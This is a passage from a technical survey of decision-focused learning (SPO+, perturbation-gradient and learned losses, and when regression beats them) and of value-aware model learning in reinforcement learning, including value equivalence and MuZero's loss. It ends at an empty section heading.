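Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, get a slope without changing the solver. Let $V(t)$ be the lowest total cost when the costs are $t$. Add a tiny multiple $h$ of the true costs $c$ to the forecast. As long as the solver's choice stays the same, $V$ rises by $h$ times the true cost of the chosen decision. The slope of $V$ in the direction of the true costs is therefore the quantity that training should lower. Gupta and Huang estimate it from two calls to the solver, in either of two ways:

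$$\text{backward:}\;\; \frac{V(\hat c) - V(\hat c - hc)}{h} \qquad\qquad \text{central:}\;\; \frac{V(\hat c + hc) - V(\hat c - hc)}{2h}$$

These are called perturbation-gradient losses. For forecast A and $h = 0.5$, the central version solves the problem at (16.5, 17) and at (6.5, 5). The lowest costs are 16.5 and 5, so the loss is 11.5, slightly below the chosen route's actual cost of 12. Because the solver picks route 1 at the first point and route 2 at the second, the loss has a nonzero slope, and gradient descent lowers the forecast for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. With $h = 0.1$, the solver picks route 2 both times, so the loss is exactly 12 but its slope is zero.

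A smaller $h$ thus makes the loss more accurate but leaves fewer training cases with a usable slope. Training can still work because it averages over many cases, some of which will be close enough to a tie. Gupta and Huang prove that the slope at a randomly drawn case is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the average loss, which isn't true of regret. If the forecasts are spread out smoothly enough, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $h$, so $h$ can shrink towards zero as the data grow.

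Gupta and Huang's main result is that when the model family doesn't contain the truth, the model that minimizes the backward loss still makes decisions as good as any model in the family can, given enough data. They say that no other differentiable surrogate had such a guarantee. In a simulation with a family of the wrong shape, repeated 100 times, the excess regret over the best model in the family vanished with their losses but not with SPO+ or the other methods they tried. They attribute the failure to justifying a surrogate by assuming that a good forecast lies near the true costs, as the last step of the SPO+ derivation does.

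Perturbation-gradient losses are not convex. Finding the true minimum of one is NP-hard in the worst case, and the guarantee covers only that minimum, which gradient descent may miss. Gupta and Huang reply that training a neural network is non-convex even with a convex loss. That is fair, but it also makes the guarantee less meaningful in practice. Their losses also don't determine the overall level of the forecast costs. Adding $k$ to both route forecasts raises both values of $V$ by $k$, so the difference stays the same.

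### Learning the loss itself

All of these methods call a solver during training. Shah and colleagues make those calls before training the forecasting model. For each training case, they draw many possible forecasts close to the true costs, solve the decision problem for each and record how good the decision was. They then fit a simple convex function to these results and train the forecasting model on that function alone.

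The simplest function they use is a weighted squared error,

$$\sum_{l} w_l (\hat c_l - c_l)^2$$

with separate weights for every training case. In a knapsack problem, where the solver packs the most valuable items that fit, the weight is high for an item that only just gets in and low for one that no plausible error would exclude. A directed version has different weights for forecasts that are too high and too low. For the two routes, overestimating route 1 can cause a wrong turn and underestimating it can't, so only the first error should carry much weight. A quadratic version also has terms for pairs of errors, because two errors can cancel out in the decision.

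Every function in these families has its minimum at the true costs. A weighted squared error with positive weights therefore holds the forecast to the true level of the costs, which SPO+ leaves free. The quadratic version may not, because training can give zero weight to an error that is the same for both routes.

Shah and colleagues tested the learned losses on three resource allocation problems. The learned losses beat training that ignored the decision on all three problems, and beat hand-designed losses on two. The more closely a learned loss agreed with the real decision loss, the better the resulting decisions were. The method assumes that the model's forecasts will end up near the true costs, because it fits the losses to samples taken from that region. When a forecast is far from the true costs, the loss has not been fitted to forecasts like it.

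### When ordinary regression does better

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that regression can give better decisions than training on a decision loss, even when only the decisions matter. This requires that the family of models contain the true relation between the features and the quantities being forecast.

Their simplest example has one feature $x$, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a decision $z$ between −1 and 1 whose expected cost is $xz$. The best decision is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when it is negative. The analyst knows that the expected cost per unit of $z$ is a straight line in $x$ with slope 1, and has to learn only where it crosses zero. Placing the crossing at $\theta$ gives an expected regret of $\theta^2/2$. Regression uses the size of every observed cost to locate the crossing, and its expected regret is $\sigma^2/2n$,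 where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations. An analyst who minimizes regret directly learns less from the same data, because any two crossings between the same neighbouring observed values of $x$ lead to identical decisions on every observation and so have the same regret on the data.

In simulations with up to 2,048 observations, regret fell roughly as $n^{-1.02}$ for regression and $n^{-0.669}$ for direct minimization, where $n$ is the number of observations. At these rates, quadrupling the data reduces regret to about 25% of its previous value with regression and about 40% with direct minimization.

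The general result depends on how often the best two options nearly tie. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best option and the next best corner of the feasible region. Hu and colleagues assume that for some $\alpha \geq 0$ and every $\delta > 0$,

$$P\big(0 < \Delta(X) \leq \delta\big) \leq (\gamma\delta/B)^{\alpha}$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a decision and $\gamma$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near ties. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret then falls at least this fast:

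$$\text{regression:}\;\; n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{direct minimization:}\;\; n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}$$

For $\alpha = 1$ the exponents are −1 and −2/3, which matches the simulation. The rate for regression arises because a forecast that is off by about $\epsilon$ can reverse the choice only where the gap is smaller than about $\epsilon$, which is a share of about $\epsilon^{\alpha}$ of cases. Each reversal adds at most about $\epsilon$ of regret, so the regret is about $\epsilon^{1+\alpha}$. With $n$ observations, $\epsilon$ is about $n^{-1/2}$.

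The conditions are fairly strict. The family must contain the truth and have limited complexity, and a small average error must imply a small error for almost every $x$. The faster rate for direct minimization also requires that exact ties almost never happen. With no limit on near ties ($\alpha = 0$), both methods have a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, and the worst-case theory shows no clear difference between them.

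Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for smooth nonlinear problems, such as deciding how much stock to order before knowing the demand, in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023). They compare maximum likelihood, followed by optimization, with choosing the parameters that would have given the best decisions on the data. When the model family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, the regret of both methods falls as $1/n$. But maximum likelihood is no more likely than the other method to exceed any given level of regret, so its advantage isn't limited to the average.

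Near the optimum, regret is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in the parameters. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimation gives those errors the smallest possible variance (the Cramér–Rao bound). A method that selects parameters by the decisions they lead to can't do better, because the decisions depend only on the parameters.

When no model in the family matches the truth, the order reverses, and learning from decisions does better than regression. More data then bring regression closer to the best average fit, but that fit may still favour the wrong route in many cases. As Gupta and Huang describe it, such a model will make its errors where cases are rare if it learns by regression, and where errors do little harm if it learns from decisions.

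### Wrong families and flexible models

Experiments on the five-by-five grid show both patterns. Elmachtoub and Grigas fitted linear models to travel costs that were polynomials of degree 1 to 8, with five features and 100 to 5,000 training cases. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ was generally best, although with 5,000 cases random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relations, did about as well. Their portfolio experiment with 50 assets followed the same pattern, but SPO+ did better only when the relation was more strongly curved than in the grid experiments.

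Hu and colleagues ran a similar grid with costs of degree 5. They trained three kinds of model, each with least squares and with SPO+, on 50 to 1,000 cases:

| Model | Better decisions from | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the right 31 terms | Least squares | Unrealistic, since nobody knows the right terms beforehand |
| Linear in the five raw features | SPO+ | The best model of this kind could still be poor |
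| Flexible kernel model | Least squares | Regret went towards zero, only slightly behind the first model |

The kernel model's results are the most useful in practice. Its family doesn't strictly contain the true relationship either, but it can approximate that relationship closely, and with this model regression did better than the decision loss. So a large gain from SPO+ over least squares is partly a sign that the model is too simple. A team that sees such a gain should try ordinary regression with a more flexible model before settling on the decision loss.

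A decision loss is most likely to be worthwhile when a more flexible model isn't an option, either because there is too little data, as with the random forests that did poorly with 100 cases, or because the firm needs a small model that people can follow. In any case, the team should compare the candidates by their regret on held-out cases, since the theorems depend on whether the model family contains the truth, and nobody can check that directly.

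Hu and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer regression. It predicts the actual costs, so people can inspect the prediction, overrule it or reuse it when the constraints change. A forecast like B, which led the firm to accept a loss-making delivery fee, is unsafe to reuse in this way.

### Comparing the methods and their cost

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues sort gradient-based decision-focused methods into four groups: those that differentiate the solution exactly, those that smooth the problem with an extra term, those that smooth it with random perturbations, and those that use surrogate losses. Their survey benchmarks eleven methods on seven problems with public code, so a team can run the same comparison on data closer to its own. A separate computational study, cited by Gupta and Huang, found SPO+ and the Fenchel–Young loss best or near-best on every benchmark it used. The Fenchel–Young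 loss is a perturbation method that averages the solver's choices over random changes to the forecast. These results are consistent with the failures that Gupta and Huang found, because a surrogate can do well on common benchmarks and still fail on a family of the wrong shape.

SPO+ is still used. For example, *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), which works with linear predictors, uses it because regret itself is too hard to minimize.

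The main practical obstacle is computing time. Most of these methods solve a decision problem for every training case in every epoch, while regression solves none. With 1,000 cases and 100 epochs, that is 100,000 problems, and a hard scheduling problem can take minutes to solve once. Researchers have reduced the computing time by storing and reusing earlier solutions, or by dropping the requirement that the decisions be whole numbers. For a linear model and a linear program, Elmachtoub and Grigas turn the training problem into one large optimization problem that standard software can solve.

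Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues tested a faster solver called DYS-Net, which finds approximate solutions using the kind of matrix operations found in neural networks. With surrogate losses, it reached about the same regret as the best existing methods on three types of problem and often cut training time to a third. Minimizing regret directly through the same solver did worse.

*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) shows how a low SPO+ loss on the training data leads, with high probability, to low regret on new cases. Gupta and Huang report that the resulting bound on regret shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training cases, if the model family contains the true model and costs are symmetric about their mean. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data. Actual regret may fall faster than the bound, but the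 comparison with regression gives little reason to expect SPO+ to do better under those conditions.

### Attacks and changing conditions

A forecast that leads to good decisions on ordinary data may fail when its inputs change. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and an ordinary regression baseline by making small, deliberately harmful changes to the features $x$:

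$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Both attacks move each feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises $J$, which is the prediction error in one attack and the regret in the other. Farhat used values of $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.15 on three problems: finding the path with the lowest total weight across a map from a computer game, choosing a portfolio, and solving a knapsack problem built from half-hourly electricity market data.

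Farhat hypothesizes that a model's robustness correlates closely with its ability to reach optimal decisions while keeping its forecasts near the true costs. The two routes suggest one possible reason. Forecasts of (10, 12) and (105, 109) both have zero SPO+ loss. If an attack raises the forecast for route 1 by 5%, the first pair becomes (10.5, 12) and the van still takes the right route, but the second becomes (110.25, 109) and the van takes the wrong one. This explanation assumes that the disturbance grows with the size of the forecast, which is plausible for only some models.

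The regret attack may make some methods look more robust than they are. Regret has no usable gradient, so Farhat computed each attack with the same approximation that the method under attack used in training. A method with poor gradients would then face a weaker attack. Testing each method on the inputs perturbed to attack the others would help to distinguish real robustness from a weak attack.

Conditions can also change without an attacker. Farhat cites work by Johnson-Yu and colleagues, who treat drift in the true costs as an opponent's move in a game. They derive bounds on decision quality under this drift and train the model to anticipate it.

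Forecast B can lead to the wrong choice even when everyone knows that costs have changed. Suppose the city puts a toll of 3 on route 1, so that the true costs become 13 for route 1 and 12 for route 2. The van should switch to route 2, but when the dispatcher adds the toll to forecast B, the costs come to 8 and 9, so the van stays on route 1. B had put the gap between the routes at 4 when it was really 2, and SPO+ did not penalize this error because it gives zero loss to any gap of at least 1. Retraining on costs that include the toll would correct the choice, but the firm would first have to notice that it needs to retrain.

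## Training a dynamics model to predict values

The delivery firm made only one decision, but in most planning problems an action also determines the state from which the planner makes its next decision. Value-aware losses penalize a wrong prediction of that state only for the resulting error in predicted value.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a loss of this kind. Their method, value-aware model learning (VAML), assumes a planner that repeats Bellman updates and then takes the action with the highest value. If the reward is known, such a planner uses the model only to compute the expected value of the next state. The loss compares this number under the true transition probabilities $P$ and the model's probabilities $\hat P$:

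$$\text{error}(s,a) = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\, V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\, V(s') \,\Big|$$

Training squares this error in value and averages it over the recorded states and actions. A large mistake about the state adds nothing to the loss if it doesn't change the value. But PAIR's *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a small mistake about the state can cause a large error in value where the value changes sharply from one state to the next. For example, a few centimetres determine whether a robot at the top of a staircase falls.

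### When the policy improves

Suppose an action leads to state A, but the model predicts state B. Both states are worth 5 under the current policy, so the value-aware loss is 0. Likelihood training would still penalize the prediction because B is not what happened. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models* (2021) draws the same contrast.

Then the policy improves as the agent learns to use an opportunity that exists in A but not in B, so A becomes worth 9 while B is still worth 5. The model was equivalent to the environment only for the old policy's values, so it is now wrong by 4, although neither the model nor the environment has changed. If another action leads to a state worth 7, the planner will choose that action and get 2 less than it could have.

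Value functions change throughout learning, so a value-aware method needs some way of dealing with values that nobody has computed yet. Farahmand and colleagues used the worst case. Their loss takes a whole set $\mathcal F$ of value functions that the planner might use, and for each recorded transition it counts the largest error that any of them gives:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{V \in \mathcal F} \Big|\, V(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)} V(s') \,\Big|^2$$

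If $\mathcal F$ includes a function that assigns A a value of 9 and B a value of 5, the loss on this transition is at least 16 from the start, so training can correct the prediction before the policy improves.

The choice of $\mathcal F$ determines which errors the loss penalizes. If $\mathcal F$ contains only constant functions, every state has the same value and the loss ignores all errors in the dynamics. If it contains every function with values between −10 and 10, some function assigns 10 to the true state and −10 to the predicted one, so mistaking any state for another gives an error of 20. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) examines a case in between, where a value may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. The worst-case error is then the Wasserstein distance, which is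 the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the outcome and the prediction are both single states, this is the distance between them. With this $\mathcal F$, the loss therefore measures ordinary error in the state and contains almost no information about the task.

Likelihood training also limits the worst-case error. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and for values no larger than $V_{\max}$ in size,

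$$\sup_{V \in \mathcal F} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{P} V - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P} V \,\Big| \;\leq\; V_{\max} \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)}$$

A divergence of 0.02 with values up to 10 gives an error of at most 2. In states where the model fits very well, the error is therefore small for every value function. The bound can be very loose, though. If the value function is constant, for example, the error is zero however large the divergence.

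### Refitting the model to the current values

Finding the worst function for every transition is hard unless $\mathcal F$ has a simple structure, for instance if all its functions are weighted sums of fixed features. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) avoids this search by using the value functions that the planner produces.

The planner in this method is value iteration, which starts from the immediate reward and applies one Bellman update after another. The first update needs only the expected reward of the next state, so a model that predicts this one number correctly is as good as the true environment. Each later update needs only the expectation of the latest value estimate $\hat V_k$. The method therefore fits a new model before each update:

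$$\hat P_{k+1} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal M} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big|\, \hat V_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)} \hat V_k(s') \,\Big|^2$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the family of models. The agent then updates its values with this model, acts on the new values to collect more data, and repeats. In the example, the data still record that the action led to A. Once the estimate for A rises to 9, the loss on that transition rises to 16 and the next fit can correct it.

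Farahmand proves that the fitted model's squared error is at most that of the best model in the family plus a term that shrinks as $n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more complex families. With unlimited data, a family that doesn't contain the truth still gives its best model for the current value function. He also bounds the average regret of the final policy after $K$ rounds:

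$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \Big[\, \bar C \max_{k} \big( \lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert + \gamma \lVert e_k \rVert \big) + 2 \gamma^{K} R_{\max} \Big]$$

Here $e_k$ is the model's error on the current values, $\varepsilon_k$ is the error in fitting the new values, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front is 180, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are very small.

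The coefficient $\bar C$ measures how much more often a state and action could occur under some sequence of policies than they occur in the data. If a policy can reach a state and action that have no data, $\bar C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Weighting errors by their effect on value makes better use of the data, but it gives no information about states and actions that the behaviour policy never visited. The 2018 paper contains no experiments, and later work found that losses of this family often perform worse than expected in practice.

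### Value equivalence

A value-aware loss can reach zero while the model is still wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models are acceptable in this sense. Let $\mathcal T_\pi v$ be the result of one Bellman update for policy $\pi$ on a function $v$ in the real environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v$ the result in the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

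$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal V$$

Adding a policy or function to the sets adds a condition that the model must satisfy, so the class of acceptable models can shrink but never grow. The true environment always satisfies every condition, and if the sets are large enough, it is the only model that does.

Suppose an action leads to state X, Y or Z with probability 0.5, 0.1 or 0.4. If the only function in $\mathcal V$ gives Y a value of 10 and the others 0, the model must assign Y a probability of 0.1 but can divide the remaining 0.9 between X and Z in any way. Adding a second function that gives Z a value of 10 and the others 0 fixes Z's probability at 0.4 and therefore X's at 0.5, so only the true model is still acceptable.

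A model with limited capacity may be unable to satisfy both conditions. Suppose its only adjustable number is the probability of X, and it always splits the remaining probability equally between Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Error in value if only Y is worth 10 | Error in value if only Z is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |
| Likelihood training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
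| Value equivalence for Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

Grimm and colleagues use a model family like this to prove that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model that the family contains. In this example, the value-equivalent model makes no error in the value it was trained on, but if Z becomes the valuable state, its error is 3, twice that of the likelihood-trained model. The two errors add up to 3 in both rows. Training for Y has moved the error to Z, which is harmless only while Z has no value. If $\mathcal V$ contains both value functions, no model in the family is value equivalent.

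### How many policies and functions it takes

A model that is correct for some functions is also correct for all their weighted sums, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. Training therefore needs only a basis, a set of functions whose weighted sums give all the others. Similarly, a model that is correct for every policy that always takes the same action is correct for all policies, since any policy only mixes those actions in each state.

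With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a known reward, suppose that $\Pi$ has $m$ policies that are linearly independent in every state and $\mathcal V$ has $k$ linearly independent functions. Grimm and colleagues bound the number of dimensions in which an acceptable model can still vary:

$$\dim \leq |S| \big(\, |S|\,|A| - mk \,\big)$$

Suppose an environment has 100 states and 4 actions. With four policies, each new function lowers the bound by 400, so 100 functions bring it to zero and leave only the true environment. With one policy, even 100 functions leave a bound of 30,000, because data about a single policy can't determine what the other actions do.

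Developers want to stop well before that point, since a small model can't reproduce the whole environment. Where they can stop depends on which value functions the planner can represent. If it represents every value function as a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, the model needs to be correct only for those $d$ features. For example, if a planner groups 10,000 states into 50 clusters and gives each cluster one value, the model needs to be correct for only 50 functions. Any model with the right probabilities of moving between clusters will serve this planner as well as the true environment would. The same model might be inaccurate for a planner that can distinguish the states within a cluster.

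### Experiments with small models

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with likelihood training on three small tasks: "four rooms", where an agent walks through a grid of connected rooms; "catch", where it catches a falling object; and cartpole. They collected data by acting at random, trained transition models in both ways, used each model to find a policy, and measured that policy's reward in the real environment. They limited the models' capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrices, which forces a model to describe the dynamics with fewer independent patterns. In cartpole, where the models were neural networks, they restricted the layers in a similar way.

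When $\mathcal V$ consisted of the value functions of randomly generated policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every setting of four rooms and catch. The advantage was largest for the most restricted models. Value equivalence also did better, by a large margin in some settings, when $\mathcal V$ came from functions the agent could represent (cluster features in catch and random neural networks in cartpole).

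This agrees with the results for single decisions, where a decision loss helped most when the model was too simple to represent the truth. However, the first comparison used the true value functions, which an agent still learning its environment doesn't have. The second comparison didn't need them, so it is closer to real use. In all three tasks, random actions probably covered much of the state space, so the experiments provide little evidence about planners that reach states outside the training data.

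### Proper value equivalence

A planner that evaluates policies doesn't need correct updates for arbitrary functions. It needs the value of each policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore applied the Bellman update $k$ times instead of once and let $k$ grow. Repeated updates for a policy converge to its value function from any starting point, so in the limit the functions drop out and only the policies remain. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

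$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value function in the model and $v_\pi$ is its value function in the environment.

Many models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Proper equivalence requires each policy's update to be right only on that policy's own value function, whereas one-step equivalence for all functions requires it to be right on every function. Models can therefore differ in anything that never affects a value. If a game has moving clouds in the background that don't affect the score, the model can move them in any way.

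Properly equivalent models can also make errors that look much more serious. In the four-rooms grid, one often moved the agent diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow. These errors cancelled out, so every policy had the same value in the model as in the real environment.

For optimal planning, $\Pi$ only needs to contain all deterministic policies, those that always choose the same action in a given state. The model and the environment each have an optimal policy that is deterministic, so if the model assigns every deterministic policy its true value, the best one in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that the set can't be smaller without further information, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one and the model could assign it too low a value.

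A planner can't exploit such a model, despite the false diagonal moves, because no deterministic policy is worth more in the model than in reality. This is only guaranteed for one reward function. If a developer adds a penalty for entering certain squares, the diagonal moves may let the agent bypass squares it would have to cross in reality, and the model's values would no longer match the real ones.

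The requirement is also far out of reach for training. With 100 states and 4 actions there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{60}$. A practical loss uses a few of them:

$$\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \big\lVert\, v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v_\pi \,\big\rVert$$

The loss measures how far a policy's real value function moves after $k$ updates in the model, since the same updates in the real environment wouldn't move it at all. Estimating real value functions takes data and computing time, but Grimm and colleagues show that the loss can instead use the successive estimates from ordinary value learning, with an extra error that shrinks as those estimates improve.

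They also trained limited-rank models of the four-rooms grid. At low capacity, models trained to match the values of only deterministic policies supported better planning than models trained to match the values of all policies. More models can match the values of the deterministic policies than of all policies, so a small family of models is more likely to contain one that does.

### Approximate value equivalence

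Real models satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allow an error of up to $\epsilon$ in the result of $k$ updates, for every policy in $\Pi$ and function in $\mathcal V$:

$$\big\lVert\, \tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v - \mathcal T^{\,k}_\pi v \,\big\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The subscript means that the error may not exceed $\epsilon$ even in the worst state, which a low average over recorded data doesn't establish.

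If the condition holds for all policies, the regret of planning in the model has a limit. Let $v^{*}$ be the optimal value function in the environment and $v_{\tilde\pi^{*}}$ the true value of the policy that is optimal in the model. Then

$$\lVert v^{*} - v_{\tilde\pi^{*}} \rVert_\infty \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma^{k}} \, \min_{c \geq 1} \big( c\,\epsilon + 2\gamma^{k} \beta_c \big)$$

The term $\beta_c$ accounts for value functions outside the training set. It is the largest distance between a real value function and its closest approximation by a weighted sum of the training functions, where the weights add up to 1 and their absolute values add up to at most $c$. A larger $c$ lets these sums approximate more value functions but multiplies the training error. If the agent improves until its value function is unlike any function in $\mathcal V$, $\beta_c$ is large and a low training error guarantees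 little. In the example with A and B, if every training function gives the two states equal values, no weighted sum of them can give the states values of 9 and 5.

Grimm and colleagues also treat the case where the training functions are estimates of all the real value functions, each off by at most $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$:

$$\lVert v^{*} - v_{\tilde\pi^{*}} \rVert_\infty \leq \frac{2\,(\epsilon + 2\gamma^{k} \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}{1-\gamma^{k}}$$

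For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 1$ this is $20\,\epsilon + 36\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, so in the worst case an error of 1 in the value estimates adds more to the loss than an error of 1 in the model. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the formula shows that a value-trained model depends on the accuracy of the value estimates.

Training on more functions lowers $\beta_c$, but it also makes it harder for a small model to keep $\epsilon$ low. In the four-rooms grid, Grimm and colleagues trained models of rank 1 to 101 on between 1 and 19 random functions. Some of the low-rank models led to better policies when trained on fewer functions. A small model may therefore work better if it is trained to be accurate for a few relevant value functions rather than many, though it will then be valid for fewer policies.

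### MuZero's training loss

The best-known model trained this way is part of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on 57 Atari games.

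MuZero's model has three networks. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and an action. The third predicts the value and the policy from a hidden state. A tree search tries many action sequences in this model, and MuZero is more likely to play the actions that the search visits more often.

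For training, MuZero takes a recorded position at time $t$, computes its hidden state and runs the model forward through the next $K = 5$ actions that the agent really took. The model receives no further observations along the way. At each step $k$ the loss compares its predictions with targets from the recording:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^{k}_t) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^{k}_t) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^{k}_t) \,\Big] + c\, \lVert \theta \rVert^{2}$$

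| Term | The model's prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell^{r}$ | Reward $r^{k}_t$ | Reward actually received, $u_{t+k}$ |
| $\ell^{v}$ | Value $v^{k}_t$ | Return $z_{t+k}$: the final result in board games, several real rewards plus a search estimate in Atari |
| $\ell^{p}$ | Policy $p^{k}_t$ | Policy $\pi_{t+k}$ that the tree search produced at that point |
| $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$ | None | None; a penalty on large parameters |

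Suppose the value target uses two real rewards, 1 and 0, followed by a search estimate of 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. If the model predicts 8.1, the squared error is 1. Training passes this error back through all the earlier steps, so it also changes how the model computes their hidden states.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a hidden state with what the agent later observed, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. Confusing A with B adds nothing to the loss if the reward, value and policy are the same in both. The policy term makes this loss stricter than one based on value alone. If the best action is left in A and right in B, confusing them adds to the loss even when both states are worth 5.

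Grimm and colleagues connected this loss with proper value equivalence in their 2021 paper. They analysed a simplified version with squared errors and no policy term, and assumed that the error in the value estimate is spread fairly smoothly over the states. For some constant $C$ and the behaviour policy $\pi$,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{MuZero}}\big] \;\geq\; \big\lVert\, v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,K}_\pi v_\pi \,\big\rVert^{2}$$

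where both sides are averages over the states that $\pi$ visits. A low MuZero loss thus implies a low error in proper value equivalence. The reverse doesn't hold, because the loss also contains the randomness of the environment. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that value-aware losses, including MuZero's, are uncalibrated as normally used, meaning that the model with the lowest loss need not be the right one.

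The inequality also covers only one policy, but the guarantee for optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. MuZero's search spends much of its time on actions that the behaviour policy would rarely take, and the proof doesn't cover their values. The game results suggest that the model is often good enough to compare these actions, but the scores also depend on a learned policy that already plays well, so the model needs to be tested separately.

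To narrow the gap, Grimm and colleagues stored earlier policies with their estimated value functions and added a loss term for each. They trained this version on the 57 Atari games for 500 million frames, far fewer than the original experiment's 20 billion, and its median score was slightly but significantly higher than that of an unmodified version trained the same way. Schrittwieser and colleagues' replay buffer, which keeps trajectories from past policies, may have some of the same effect. Both methods add only policies that the agent has already used. The loss still omits the better policy that a search is about to find, and the planner most needs the model to predict that policy's value.

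## Correcting value-based losses that fail in practice

In theory, a value-aware loss should help most when a model is too small to get everything right. But in early tests with neural networks, plain likelihood training often did better. *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues, 2020) combined value-aware training with actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that judges its actions. Likelihood training often performed better and needed less computation in continuous domains, where states and actions are quantities such as joint angles and forces. The paper concluded that the theoretical guarantees of value-aware training don't ensure better performance on the task.

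Later papers traced the poor results to several causes, most of which can be fixed. One is that the critic keeps changing, so a developer who simply replaces the likelihood loss in an existing algorithm with a value-aware one may train the model on outdated value estimates. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models* identifies this problem and proposes a remedy. With it, agents using any of the value-aware losses tested could solve several simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

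### Values where there are no data

Up-to-date value estimates can still be wrong in states the agent has never visited. A value network outputs a number for any input, including physically impossible states, but it has learned meaningful values only where it has data.

Suppose a pendulum's real next state has a value of 5. The model predicts an impossible speed, for which the value network also happens to output 5. The value-aware loss is zero, so training does not correct the prediction. The next update of the value network then changes its output for the impossible speed to −40. The loss jumps to 45² = 2,025, but its gradient is computed at a state unlike any the value network was trained on, so it may push the prediction even further from the real state. This resembles a planner exploiting a model's errors, except that here the model's training exploits the value network's errors.

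Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in a simulated pendulum task. They first trained an agent without a model and saved its value function every 200 environment steps. They then trained models on these value functions in order, switching to the next every 1,000 training steps. A linear model was stable under the value-aware loss and had the lowest value error. A network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons fitted the first value function well but diverged rapidly once the value function changed. Its predictions had settled on states the pendulum cannot reach. More data would probably not have prevented this, because the training states already covered the whole state space evenly.

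### Weighting errors by the value gradient

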